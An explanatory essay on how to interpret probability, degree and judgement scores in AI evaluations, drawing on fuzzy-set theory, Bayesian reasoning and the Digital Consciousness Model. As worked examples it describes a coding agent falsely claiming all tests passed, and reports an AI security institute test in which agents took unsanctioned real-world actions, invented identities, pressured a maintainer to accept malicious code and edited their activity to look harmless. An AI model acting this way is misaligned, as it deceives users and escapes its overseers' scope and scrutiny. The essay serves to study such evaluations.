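# What confidence and uncertainty scores in AI evaluations mean

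## The scores in question and four ways to read them

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators usually give the result as a number, a percentage or a word such as "low". Here, a score is any number that an evaluation attaches to an AI system or to one of its outputs. The same score can have several meanings, and readers can't tell from the number alone which one its author intended.

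Take a single case. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, tells the user that all the tests pass. The transcript, which is the full record of the session, shows that the agent ran only half of them. An evaluator attaches the score 0.7 to the claim "this transcript is deceptive". The evaluator could mean any of the following:

- Class probability. The score is the probability that a thing belongs to a class: the transcript either is deceptive or is not, and there is a 70% chance that it is.
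- Degree. The score is the extent to which a thing has a property that comes in degrees: the transcript is deceptive to degree 0.7.
- Shared properties. The score is the share of a list of properties that a thing has: the evaluator keeps a list of ten marks of deception, and the transcript has seven of them.
- Expected judgement. The score is the judgement that people would probably give: if 100 people read the transcript, about 70 would call it deceptive.

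These readings, or statements of what a score means, respond differently to new evidence. Suppose investigators find that, before reporting to the user, the agent wrote in its working notes that it had skipped half the tests. A class probability should move close to 1. The share of listed properties rises if the list includes "the agent knew the truth", and otherwise stays the same. The expected judgement changes only if the readers see the notes. A degree may also rise, but once every fact about the session is known, no further discovery can change it.

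The evaluator's next step also differs. An evaluator with a class probability of 0.7 has a reason to look for more evidence, while one with a degree of 0.7 may already have all the evidence there is and has to decide how much deceptiveness is too much.

### The kinds of score

Six kinds of score recur in AI evaluation:

- Classifier outputs. Developers train a program on examples that already carry labels. For each new item the program computes a raw value per class and converts these values into numbers that add up to 1.
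- Ratings by an AI judge. A language model reads the output of another model and marks it according to written instructions, for example 7 out of 10.
- Benchmark percentages. A model attempts a fixed set of tasks, and the score is the share that it gets right.
- Composite indices. Evaluators combine several results into one figure with a set of weights, as in the AGI Score, the source of the statement that a model is 57% of the way to artificial general intelligence.
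- Stated credences. A person or a model gives a number for how strongly they believe a claim, such as "30% by 2030".
- Risk words. A company or a panel weighs its evidence and chooses a word from a short scale: "low", "moderate", "high". There is no number, but many readers will supply one.

Scores of the same kind can require different readings. For example, two classifiers might both give the transcript 0.7. One learned from sessions in which the experimenters had secretly instructed half of the agents to lie, so each label records a fact about the session. The other learned from the votes of paid raters. The first score could be read as a class probability, and the second as an expected judgement.

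A common way to measure certainty is to ask a user to mark it on a scale from 0 to n and divide the mark by n, so that 7 on a ten-point scale becomes 0.7. In *Likert-Scale Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, Lorkowski and Kreinovich use decision theory to analyse this practice. They conclude that the resulting number combines how probable the user thinks the claim is with how much the user values the outcomes (the user's utility). The paper is about human users, and whether an AI judge's marks combine the same two things is an open question. If they do, dividing by n does not separate them.

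### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the word

Four terms come up throughout.

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the transcripts it scores 0.7 are deceptive.

A vague property has no agreed sharp boundary. Tallness is the standard example. Hampton notes in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall.

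A borderline case is one where a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when the facts are known. A man of middling height is a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall.

The phrase "turn out to be deceptive" in the definition of calibration implies that every transcript has a definite answer, but a borderline case may not have one. A score of 0.7 can therefore reflect uncertainty about the facts or about whether the word "deceptive" applies to them.

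Kathryn Laskey, a researcher on probabilistic reasoning, proposed a "clarity test" to separate them in a message to a mailing list on uncertainty in AI. Bilgic (2000) quoted the message at length in *Re: Fuzzy sets vs. Bayesian Network*. Under this test, probability is the right tool if a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, could answer the question unambiguously. Laskey's example was her son Robbie. The clairvoyant could say whether he will be between 175 and 176 centimetres tall as an adult, so it makes sense to put a probability on that, but could not say unambiguously whether he will be tall.

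The test also applies to questions about the coding agent. "Did the agent run all the tests?" passes, and so does "Did its notes record that it had skipped some?" "Was the transcript deceptive?" may not pass, because a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the session could still be unsure whether a careless summary counts as deception.

The two sorts of uncertainty can easily produce the same figure. Suppose everyone agrees a man is tall if he is above 180 cm, but nobody has measured John. The best estimate of his height is 182.6 cm, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The cut-off is 0.52 standard deviations below the estimate, so the probability that John is tall is 0.70. Suppose instead we know John is exactly 182.6 cm tall, but speakers disagree about where "tall" begins. Their cut-offs follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard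 deviation of 5 cm. The share of speakers who would call John tall is also 0.70.

A tape measure would turn the 0.70 for the unmeasured John into 0 or 1, but it would not change the score for the measured John, whose height is already known. Doubt about John's height and doubt about the word are often present together. If they are independent, the same figures give 0.64, which doesn't show how much of the doubt comes from each source. *An information-based discussion of borderline cases* makes the similar point, without numbers, that several quite different situations all lead to the same division into clear cases, clear non-cases and a borderline region.

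### What "John is tall to degree 0.7" means

The question about the transcript came up earlier with fuzzy sets, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. A thing can belong partly to a fuzzy set. A membership function assigns each thing a number from 0 to 1, called its degree of membership. For example, John might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.7. Researchers soon had rules for calculating with these numbers but did not agree on what they measured. Laskey complained in her message that she had asked several people in the field what a degree of membership means in operational terms, without success.

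In *Measurement of Membership Functions*, Bilgiç and Türkşen (1999) reviewed the existing answers and distinguished five views. The table gives each view's account of John and the closest of the four readings.

| View | What "John is tall to degree 0.7" means | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 70% of respondents say that John is tall | Expected judgement |
| Random set | 70% of respondents give a range of heights for "tall" that includes John's | Expected judgement |
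| Similarity | John resembles a clearly tall man to degree 0.7 | Degree |
| Utility | Calling John tall is worth 0.7 to the speaker | None |
| Measurement | Comparisons with other men put John at 0.7 on a scale of tallness | Degree |

The match is imperfect in every row, but closest for the likelihood view. *The probatilistic Quantifier Fuzzification Mechanism FA* (2014) describes this view as a vote. Each member of a group says whether a man of height h is tall, and the degree is the share who say yes. The paper's example has four voters, so the degree can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This share is an expected judgement. But the paper then equates it with the probability that "h is tall", which sounds like a class probability, a claim about the man rather than the voters.

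*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) discusses this slide in its response to Peter Cheeseman, who held that membership in "young" is just a conditional probability, the probability that someone is young given an age of x. The paper replies that once the age is fixed, an ordinary event that depends only on age has either occurred or not, so its probability is 0 or 1. Anyone who accepts a value strictly between 0 and 1 has therefore accepted that "young" is not an ordinary event and is using degrees of membership again. The clarity test gives the same result, because any uncertainty that remains once the facts are fixed is about what the word means.

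In the random-set view, respondents give the range of heights they consider tall instead of judging whether John is tall. The two polls agree as long as each person calls John tall exactly when his height is in their range. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge* adds that "random" may be the wrong word when the weights on the ranges are not frequencies. For example, the weights may reflect one person's hesitation between several definitions of "tall", and a score of 0.7 based on them is not a forecast of how a crowd would answer.

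*Vague Concepts and Fuzzy Sets* describes the similarity view, in which some undoubtedly tall men serve as prototypes and John's degree of tallness is his similarity to the nearest one. Height varies along one dimension, so similarity is distance along it. Deception has many features, so an evaluator might compute similarity by counting the features a transcript shares with a textbook case. The score would then measure shared properties instead of degree.

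The measurement view faces a regress. If "tall to degree 0.7" is itself imprecise, it seems to need a degree of its own, and so on. Rapoport and colleagues describe Norwich and Türkşen's proposed solution, which is to elicit the grade repeatedly from the same person in a well-defined context rather than treat it as a fixed quantity. Even then, comparisons that only rank men by height justify "John is taller than Paul" but not "twice as tall".

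The utility view has no counterpart among the four readings. Laskey suggested it as a way to account for the consequences of using a word wrongly. Those consequences differ for a regulator about to impose a fine and a researcher looking for interesting transcripts, so the two could give the same transcript different numbers while agreeing on every fact and on the meaning of "deceptive".

The table omits class probability because John's height is treated as known in all five views. The Perspective toxicity score for online comments belongs with the expected judgements.

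Bilgiç and Türkşen stress that different interpretations call for different methods of eliciting the numbers. Cornelissen, van den Berg and colleagues (2002) show in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge for Fuzzy Evaluation of Agricultural Production Systems* how the method affects what a score means. If experts answer yes or no, a score of 0.6 means 60% of them said yes. If each expert rates the case from 0 to 1, an average of 0.6 means the case resembles a typical one to degree 0.6.

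They also asked 13 experts at what density laying hens become too crowded. Each expert gave a range between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, and they turned these ranges into scores in two ways. In the first, they averaged the ranges, which gave 6.2 to 11.6 hens per square metre, and drew a straight line from 1 down to 0 between those densities. In the second, they took the midpoint of each expert's range as a cut-off and scored each density by the share of experts whose cut-off was at least that high. At 9 hens both methods give about 0.5. At 7 hens the line gives 0.85 and the share is 0.6. At 13 hens the line gives 0, but the share is still 0.2 because two experts had cut-offs that high.

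How a score is read also determines how it can be used in calculations. Under Zadeh's original rules, "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "or" takes the larger of two degrees. If the transcript is deceptive to degree 0.7, then "deceptive or not deceptive" holds to degree 0.7, the larger of 0.7 and 0.3. If 0.7 is instead a probability, the same statement has probability 1.

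## The probability that a system belongs to a class

If the 0.7 for the coding agent's transcript is a class probability, it measures uncertainty about the fact of whether the transcript is deceptive. It takes some work to say what the corresponding fact would be for several of the words evaluators use.

### The fact behind the score

The coding agent deceived the user if it had the information that half the tests had not run and wrote that all of them passed in order to make the user believe it. Investigators can check the agent's working notes to see whether it had that information, but they have to infer its purpose in writing that the tests passed.

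The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this difficulty in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or to what extent it believed the exercise was fictional. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute described the sequence as "potentially deceptive" behaviour.

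Whether a probability is appropriate here depends on how "deceiving" is defined. If it means producing false statements for others to rely on, the fake identities meet the definition and the probability is close to 1. If it means intending to mislead a real person, the answer depends on what the agent took to be real, and a value between 0 and 1 makes sense.

"Dangerous" describes a disposition, as "fragile" does. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and whether a model is dangerous likewise depends on what it would do under stated conditions. For example, "dangerous" could mean that the model would act outside its instructions in at least one run in twenty if it had open internet access and the developer's cyber filters were off. Whether it would do so with the filters on is a separate question that may have a different answer. If no conditions or threshold are given, "there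 is a 10% chance that this model is dangerous" doesn't refer to a definite fact.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual philosophical definition of "conscious", under which a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system. The paper treats consciousness as either present or absent, though Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and that there may be borderline cases. A probability that "the chatbot is conscious" must also specify what "the chatbot" refers to. It could be the model itself, the hardware running it, a single conversation, or a character that persists across conversations, a distinction that *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) cites from the philosopher David Chalmers.

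### Frequencies, propensities and credences

Even if there is a well-defined fact about whether a system belongs to a class, it is unclear what a probability of 0.7 would measure. The three main accounts of probability differ most on single cases, such as one particular model.

On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in a class that have some property, or the value this share would approach as the number of cases grew without limit. On this account, "The model acts out of scope with probability 0.2" describes a long series of runs and implies nothing about any one of them. Richard von Mises, who defended this account in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928), held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By the same reasoning, "the probability that this model is conscious" has no meaning unless it is short for a statement about a series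 of similar models.

Karl Popper developed the propensity account in the 1950s partly to give single cases a probability. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. For example, a loaded die has a tendency to land on six even if someone throws it only once. The account fits the next run of a language model fairly well, because these models normally choose each piece of text by a random draw and so can behave differently when someone repeats the same test. It is a poor fit for facts that are already settled. If a model already either is or is not conscious, there is no outcome still to be produced.

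Paul Humphreys raised a related problem in *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities* (1985). Suppose an evaluator wants to know how probable it is that a deceptive agent wrote a given transcript. A deceptive agent may have a propensity to write such a transcript, but the transcript has no propensity to have come from a deceptive agent, because causes produce effects and not the reverse. The probability the evaluator wants therefore can't be a propensity of the transcript.

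On the credence account, a probability is someone's degree of belief in a claim, given their evidence. It can apply to any claim with a definite answer, including claims about one model or about the past, but it depends on the evaluator's information as well as on the model. For example, an evaluator who has read the agent's working notes can give a transcript 0.95 while one who hasn't gives it 0.7, without either being mistaken.

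A score for "this transcript is deceptive" or "this model is conscious" can therefore be a class probability only if it is a credence. A score for "the next run will go out of scope" can be interpreted under any of the three accounts.

### Why credences should follow the rules of probability

Beliefs do not automatically obey the rules of probability. An evaluator might have a credence of 0.7 that a transcript is deceptive and 0.5 that it is not, although the two should add up to 1. There are two well-known arguments that holding such credences is a mistake.

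The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) and Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s. It treats a credence as the price, in pounds, that an evaluator considers fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. If her credences are 0.7 in "deceptive" and 0.5 in "not deceptive", she will pay £1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one pays out, so she is certain to lose 20p. If her credences are 0.7 and 0.2, she will sell both tickets for 90p and have to pay out £1, so she is certain to lose 10p. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1. Similar bets exist for the other rules of probability.

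One objection is that betting prices reflect more than beliefs. Someone who can't afford to lose may turn down a bet they consider fair, and someone who notices the trap can refuse the second ticket. Also, nobody knows how to settle a bet on AI consciousness, so the predicted loss never happens. Defenders reply that the bets are hypothetical, and that the evaluator is inconsistent in valuing a guaranteed £1 at £1.20, whether or not any money changes hands.

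The scoring-rule argument is about accuracy rather than money. A scoring rule penalises credences for their distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score uses the squared distance. The table compares the evaluator's credences with 0.6 and 0.4, which do add up to 1.

| Credences in "deceptive" and "not deceptive" | Penalty if deceptive | Penalty if not deceptive |
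|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate in both cases, so the evaluator can improve her accuracy without learning anything about the transcript. James Joyce proved a general version of this result for a family of accuracy measures in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). If a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, some set that follows them is more accurate in every possible case.

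Patrick Maher objected in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002) that the result depends on the choice of measure. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the two pairs get the same penalty, 0.8 if the transcript is deceptive and 1.2 if it is not. The usual reply is that plain distance is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure expects a smaller penalty from announcing 1 than from announcing 0.7. But calculating that expected penalty requires treating 0.7 as a probability, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

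Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that an evaluator's credences must be consistent with each other. An evaluator who assigns 0.01 to a system belonging to a class and 0.99 to it not belonging meets this requirement as well as one who assigns 0.7 and 0.3. Evaluators need evidence to choose between such pairs, and the most obvious evidence is how often similar systems have belonged to the class.

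### Which runs to count

Any such frequency depends on which cases count as similar, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both groups, and the two frequencies support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

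The AISI test has the same problem. The institute set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5.

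| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The 8% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models, and it is not the rate for any single model. If each of the seven models had had the same number of runs and kept its own rate, the overall share would have been 3.4%. Counting models instead of runs, two of the seven misbehaved, which is 29%.

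The narrowest class available may not be the best one to use, because narrow classes contain few cases. The five models with no incidents had about nine runs each on average, and a model that goes out of scope in a quarter of its runs would still have no incidents in nine runs about 8% of the time. One could also narrow the Mythos 5 runs to those in which a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this kind of behaviour, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The narrowest possible class is a single run, where the frequency is either 0 or 1.

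The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine Mythos 5 runs with incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the model's usual behaviour than nine separate discoveries of the same trick would be. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing.

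Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty also affects other accounts of probability besides the frequency account. A propensity belongs to a kind of set-up, so someone has to specify which features of the set-up matter. An account based on credences avoids the problem only if it accepts any consistent set of beliefs, and then it gives no guidance about what to believe. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, the probability of unsanctioned action given that the run is one of the 122 can differ from the probability given that the model is Mythos 5, and both can be correct, but there is no unconditional probability of unsanctioned action. He accepts that this leaves open the practical question of which conditional probability should guide a decision.

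In *On Individual Risk* (2017), Philip Dawid asks what it could mean to say that one person has a 30% risk of some event. He distinguishes two approaches. One assigns each member of a group the group's frequency, which requires choosing a group. The other assigns each individual a probability and checks these probabilities against outcomes in many groups. Dawid showed that, under the second approach, the available information determines the risk in the long run. Two forecasters with the same information must eventually agree if each one's forecasts match the observed frequencies in every subset that a computable rule could pick out in advance.

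However, the correct probability can depend on what information the evaluators have. For the coding agent, the correct value would be different for evaluators who see only the final message than for those who also see the working notes. Dawid's result also requires a long series of cases with known outcomes. AISI has at least the beginnings of such a series for unsanctioned actions, but no one has any such cases for consciousness.

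### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when evidence comes in. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the ratio is 3. A prior of 1/6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 5, or a probability of 0.375. A prior of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

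Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 100 of 600 systems belong to the class. The evidence shows up in 60 of those 100 (60%) and in 100 of the other 500 (20%), so it is three times as common among members. Of the 160 systems that show the evidence, 60 are members, so the probability that a system with the evidence belongs to the class is 60/160, or 0.375.

Two evaluators who agree about the evidence can still report probabilities of 0.375 and 0.75 if they started from different priors. For an evaluator with a prior of 1/6 to reach 0.75, the evidence would have to be 15 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

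More evidence reduces the gap between the posteriors. After five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the posteriors are 0.98 and 0.996. This calculation requires the pieces to be independent. Two such pieces move a prior of 1/6 to 0.64, but if the second repeats the first, the posterior should stay at 0.375, its value after one piece. Shiller and colleagues use Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

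### The Digital Consciousness Model

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM) in January 2026. The model uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a system is conscious, separately for each of 13 "stances". Some stances are scientific theories. Global Workspace Theory, for example, links consciousness to a central store that makes selected information available to the rest of the system. Others are informal, such as the "person-like" stance, on which a system is more likely to be conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person.

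Below the stances are 20 general features, such as intelligence, self-modelling and biological similarity. Below these are 206 indicators that are easier to observe, such as being carbon-based, which is an indicator of biological similarity. For each stance, the authors rated how much more common each feature should be among conscious systems ("support") and how rare it should be among systems that are not conscious ("demandingness"). These ratings determine how strongly the feature counts for or against consciousness. If support and demandingness are both strong, the feature's presence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.3. If non-conscious systems usually have the feature too, its presence multiplies the odds by only 1.1, while its absence multiplies them by 0.14.

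Shiller and colleagues then collected the data:

1. Experts gave a probability that the system has each indicator. There were 16 expert surveys for 2024 language models, six of them complete, and two for chickens. The authors filled in the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s.
2. For each run of the model, a program marked every indicator as present or absent at random, using the average of the experts' probabilities.
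3. Starting from a prior of 1/6, the model calculated a posterior for each stance. The authors repeated this for hundreds of sets of indicators and took the median.
4. They averaged the results across stances, giving more weight to those that a separate group of 13 experts had rated as more plausible.

| System | Lowest median for a stance | Highest median for a stance | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
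| 2024 language models | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ELIZA | not given | 0.03 | 0.006 |

For language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the stance based on cognitive complexity gave the highest probability. The stance based on analogy with living organisms and the one that requires electromagnetic fields of the right kind gave the lowest. Four stances ended above the prior of 1/6 and nine below it.

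The paper warns against taking its absolute values at face value, for example by concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. That figure depends heavily on a prior that the paper does not claim is correct. The prior was set at 1/6 partly because this makes the differences between systems easy to see. With a very low or very high prior, the results bunch together.

The researchers have more confidence in the comparisons. The combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43 for 2024 language models, 4.6 for chickens and 28 for humans. Readers can roughly apply these ratios to their own priors. A ratio of 0.43 turns a prior of 1/2 into 0.30 and a prior of 1/100 into about 0.004. When the researchers tried other priors, the ranking of the four systems stayed the same, and the evidence almost always moved the probability in the same direction.

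Choosing one's own prior is harder than it sounds. The blog post *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* points out that a prior differs from the probability someone would give today, because people already know a lot about chickens and language models. Someone who doubts that chatbots are conscious because they have no bodies has already used one of the model's indicators as evidence. Starting from that doubt and then applying the 0.43 would count the missing body twice. The model also leaves out what people know about their own consciousness from introspection, which is one reason it gives humans only 0.85.

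The prior also brings back the reference class problem. Shiller and colleagues explain that the prior can be understood as the share of conscious systems in some class, and ask whether that class should be all complex machines, all computers or all chatbots developed after 2022. Chandaria and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the DCM, raise a similar problem for the likelihood ratios, stressing that a ratio worked out for humans may not carry over to systems built very differently. Talking about one's feelings might be good evidence of consciousness in an animal that had never heard anyone do so, but weaker evidence in a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of human text about feelings. If a test cannot be applied to a system, the missing result should leave the probability of consciousness unchanged.

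### What the weighted average is a probability of

An average over rival theories can be an ordinary probability. Suppose an evaluator is certain that exactly one of two theories is true and gives each a credence of 0.5. If a system has a 0.6 probability of being conscious on one theory and 0.1 on the other, her credence that it is conscious should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. This works only if the theories exclude one another and cover every possibility, and the weights are her credences in them after seeing the evidence.

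The DCM does not meet all these conditions. Shiller and colleagues say that their list of stances is incomplete, and they call the averaging step "non-Bayesian". They considered adding an unknown theory to the list but had no basis for giving it a weight or deciding what it would predict. If unknown theories received 20% of the weight and implied a 50% chance that language models are conscious, the overall result would rise from 0.08 to about 0.16, close to its starting value.

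The weights are not credences in competing theories either. Experts rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. If these ratings were probabilities in tenths, and only one stance could be true, each expert's ratings would add up to at most 10. One expert's add up to 67, which is reasonable for someone who finds several approaches promising. Dividing the ratings by their total does not turn them into the expert's credences.

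The weights also don't change in response to evidence about the theories. The pure version of recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback loops, gives humans a score of only 0.60. The paper acknowledges that a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt the stance, but the model still gives it the same weight when assessing language models.

Because the weights are fixed, even the direction of the evidence can depend on the prior. For example, the two most extreme results for language models, 0.57 and 0.02, average 0.295 when weighted equally. This is above the prior of 1/6, so the evidence appears to favour consciousness. With a prior of 1/2, the same likelihood ratios give 0.87 and 0.09, which average 0.48, slightly below the prior. Tests in the paper suggest that this reversal does not happen with the full set of 13 stances and the priors tried. Still, because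 averaging with fixed weights can have this effect, the 0.43 is a summary of the averaged results, not a likelihood ratio that would hold for every prior.

The 0.08 is easier to defend as a summary of expert opinion. A co-author suggested this in the comments on Shiller, Clatterbuck, Duffy and colleagues' *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* (2026). He said he has a favourite stance but did not argue for giving it more weight, because there is a tension between producing the right probabilities and producing ones that could serve as a consensus. Read this way, the 0.08 is closer to an expected judgement than to anyone's credence that language models are conscious.

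A commenter on the same post objected to guessing the weights at all. In the commenter's example, people who know no physics are asked how gravity depends on distance, and 60% choose the correct exponent of −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The weighted average is −45.2, which is absurd even though most of them were right. The commenter concluded that when theories disagree this much, people should do more research before acting on an average.

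Another commenter distrusted the theories themselves and said the model felt somewhat like "cargo cult science", though they added that this was harsher than their actual view. The authors replied that such scepticism could be its own stance, under which every feature is weak evidence and the posterior stays close to the prior. They also argued that a framework is worth having before the science matures because researchers can add new findings to it. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes a possible example from July 2026, when researchers at Anthropic found a structure inside a Claude model that they compared to a global workspace. That finding might raise the probability under Global Workspace Theory but have little effect on it under a stance based on resemblance to living organisms.

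Chandaria and colleagues built a Bayesian model that groups theories by the level of description at which they locate consciousness, from outward behaviour to the interaction of an organism with its environment. The model's probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the researchers weighted the levels and read the evidence. They caution that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not an empirical estimate of where the true probability lies.

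## The degree to which a system has a vague property

If a score measures a degree, 0.7 can be the final answer even when the evaluator knows every relevant fact. Suppose whether a coding agent is autonomous depends only on how long it can work before it needs a person's help. An evaluator times an agent at 380 minutes and reports that it is autonomous to degree 0.7.

### From a measurement to a degree

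John's height can be measured, but whether he is tall also depends on a comparison group and a standard. At 182.6 cm, he is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. People who agree on the group can still disagree about how far above its average a man must be to count as tall.

Speakers often leave the comparison group unstated. In *Towards a Probabilistic Semantics for Vague Adjectives*, Sutton points out that "x is tall" gives a hearer almost no idea of x's size until the hearer knows whether x is a mountain, a molehill or a mouse. Naming the kind of thing may not be enough. Sutton repeats an example from the literature of a car that is an expensive BMW but not expensive for a BMW, because it is the company's cheapest model. Similarly, "a dangerous frontier model" could mean one that is dangerous compared with most software or with other frontier models.

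Standards also vary from person to person. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old differ on who counts as "old", and people's own height partly influences whom they call tall. An engineer who leaves agents running overnight may likewise have a higher standard for calling an agent "autonomous" than someone who has only used chatbots.

The evaluator therefore needs more than the 380 minutes to arrive at 0.7. The measurements put the agents in order, from least to most autonomous. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues explain in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization* that to turn such an order into degrees, someone has to decide which cases get 0, which get 1, and how the degree rises in between. Suppose speakers agree that a coding agent is clearly not autonomous if it needs help within 100 minutes, and clearly autonomous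 if it can work for 500. If the evaluator draws a straight line between these two points, 380 minutes is 280/400 of the way along, which gives 0.7.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest a quick way to test whether a property comes in degrees, by putting "very" in front of the word. "Very tall" and "very autonomous" make sense, but "very single" does not. "Very deceptive" and "very intelligent" make sense too, but these properties are harder to score than height because speakers leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them. For categories with many features, such as "bird", Dubois and colleagues think a few ranked levels are more suitable than a numerical scale.

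### Zadeh's rules

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) illustrated degrees of membership with the class of numbers much greater than 1. He suggested that 5 might belong to this class to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 to degree 1. He called such an assignment precise but subjective.

In Zadeh's rules, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of their two degrees, and the degree of "A or B" is the larger. If an agent is autonomous to degree 0.7 and reliable to degree 0.4, it is "not autonomous" to degree 0.3, "autonomous and reliable" to degree 0.4, and "autonomous or reliable" to degree 0.7.

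These rules are convenient because the evaluator doesn't have to know how autonomy and reliability are related. She would need to know that if she were combining probabilities. If the agent had a 0.7 probability of passing one test and a 0.4 probability of passing another, the probability of passing both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how often the two successes coincide. Zadeh stressed that degrees of membership have nothing to do with statistics.

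### "Tall and not tall"

If a man is tall to degree 0.5, he is also "not tall" to degree 0.5. Zadeh's rules give an "and" statement the smaller of its parts' degrees, so "he is tall and not tall" is true to degree 0.5. But that statement looks like a contradiction, which should get 0.

Fine (1975) generalized the objection in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. If degrees can describe vagueness, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" might each get 0.5. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" repeats one claim, so it should also get 0.5. "The blob is pink and red" should get 0, because the two colours exclude each other. Both sentences use "and" to join two claims of degree 0.5, so no rule based only on those two numbers can give both answers.

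Changing the rule for "and" replaces one problem with another. One alternative, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result is negative. If someone is tall to degree 0.5, "tall and not tall" correctly gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, but "tall and tall" also gets 0, when it should get 0.5 because it means the same as "tall".

Some defenders of Zadeh's rule deny that the result is a mistake. People who say that a man "is and isn't tall" may be correctly describing a borderline case. *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) describes an experiment in which David Ripley showed participants a circle and a square at various distances apart and asked how far they agreed that the circle "is near the square and it isn't near the square". Participants were somewhat more willing to agree in borderline cases, though Lawry calls the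 results inconclusive.

Even if speakers accept such sentences, Zadeh's rules give some comparisons the wrong degree. A second agent that can work for 300 minutes is autonomous to degree 0.5. "The 300-minute agent is autonomous and the 380-minute agent is not" then gets 0.3, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3. It should get 0, because the 380-minute agent meets any standard that the 300-minute agent meets.

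The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by denying that the degrees of A and B alone determine the degree of "A and B". *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* (Keefe 2021) describes and criticises Edgington's theory. Edgington calls her degrees "verities" and defines them as closeness to clear truth. They follow the rules of probability, although they need not measure uncertainty about any fact. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if speakers decided to count A as definitely true.

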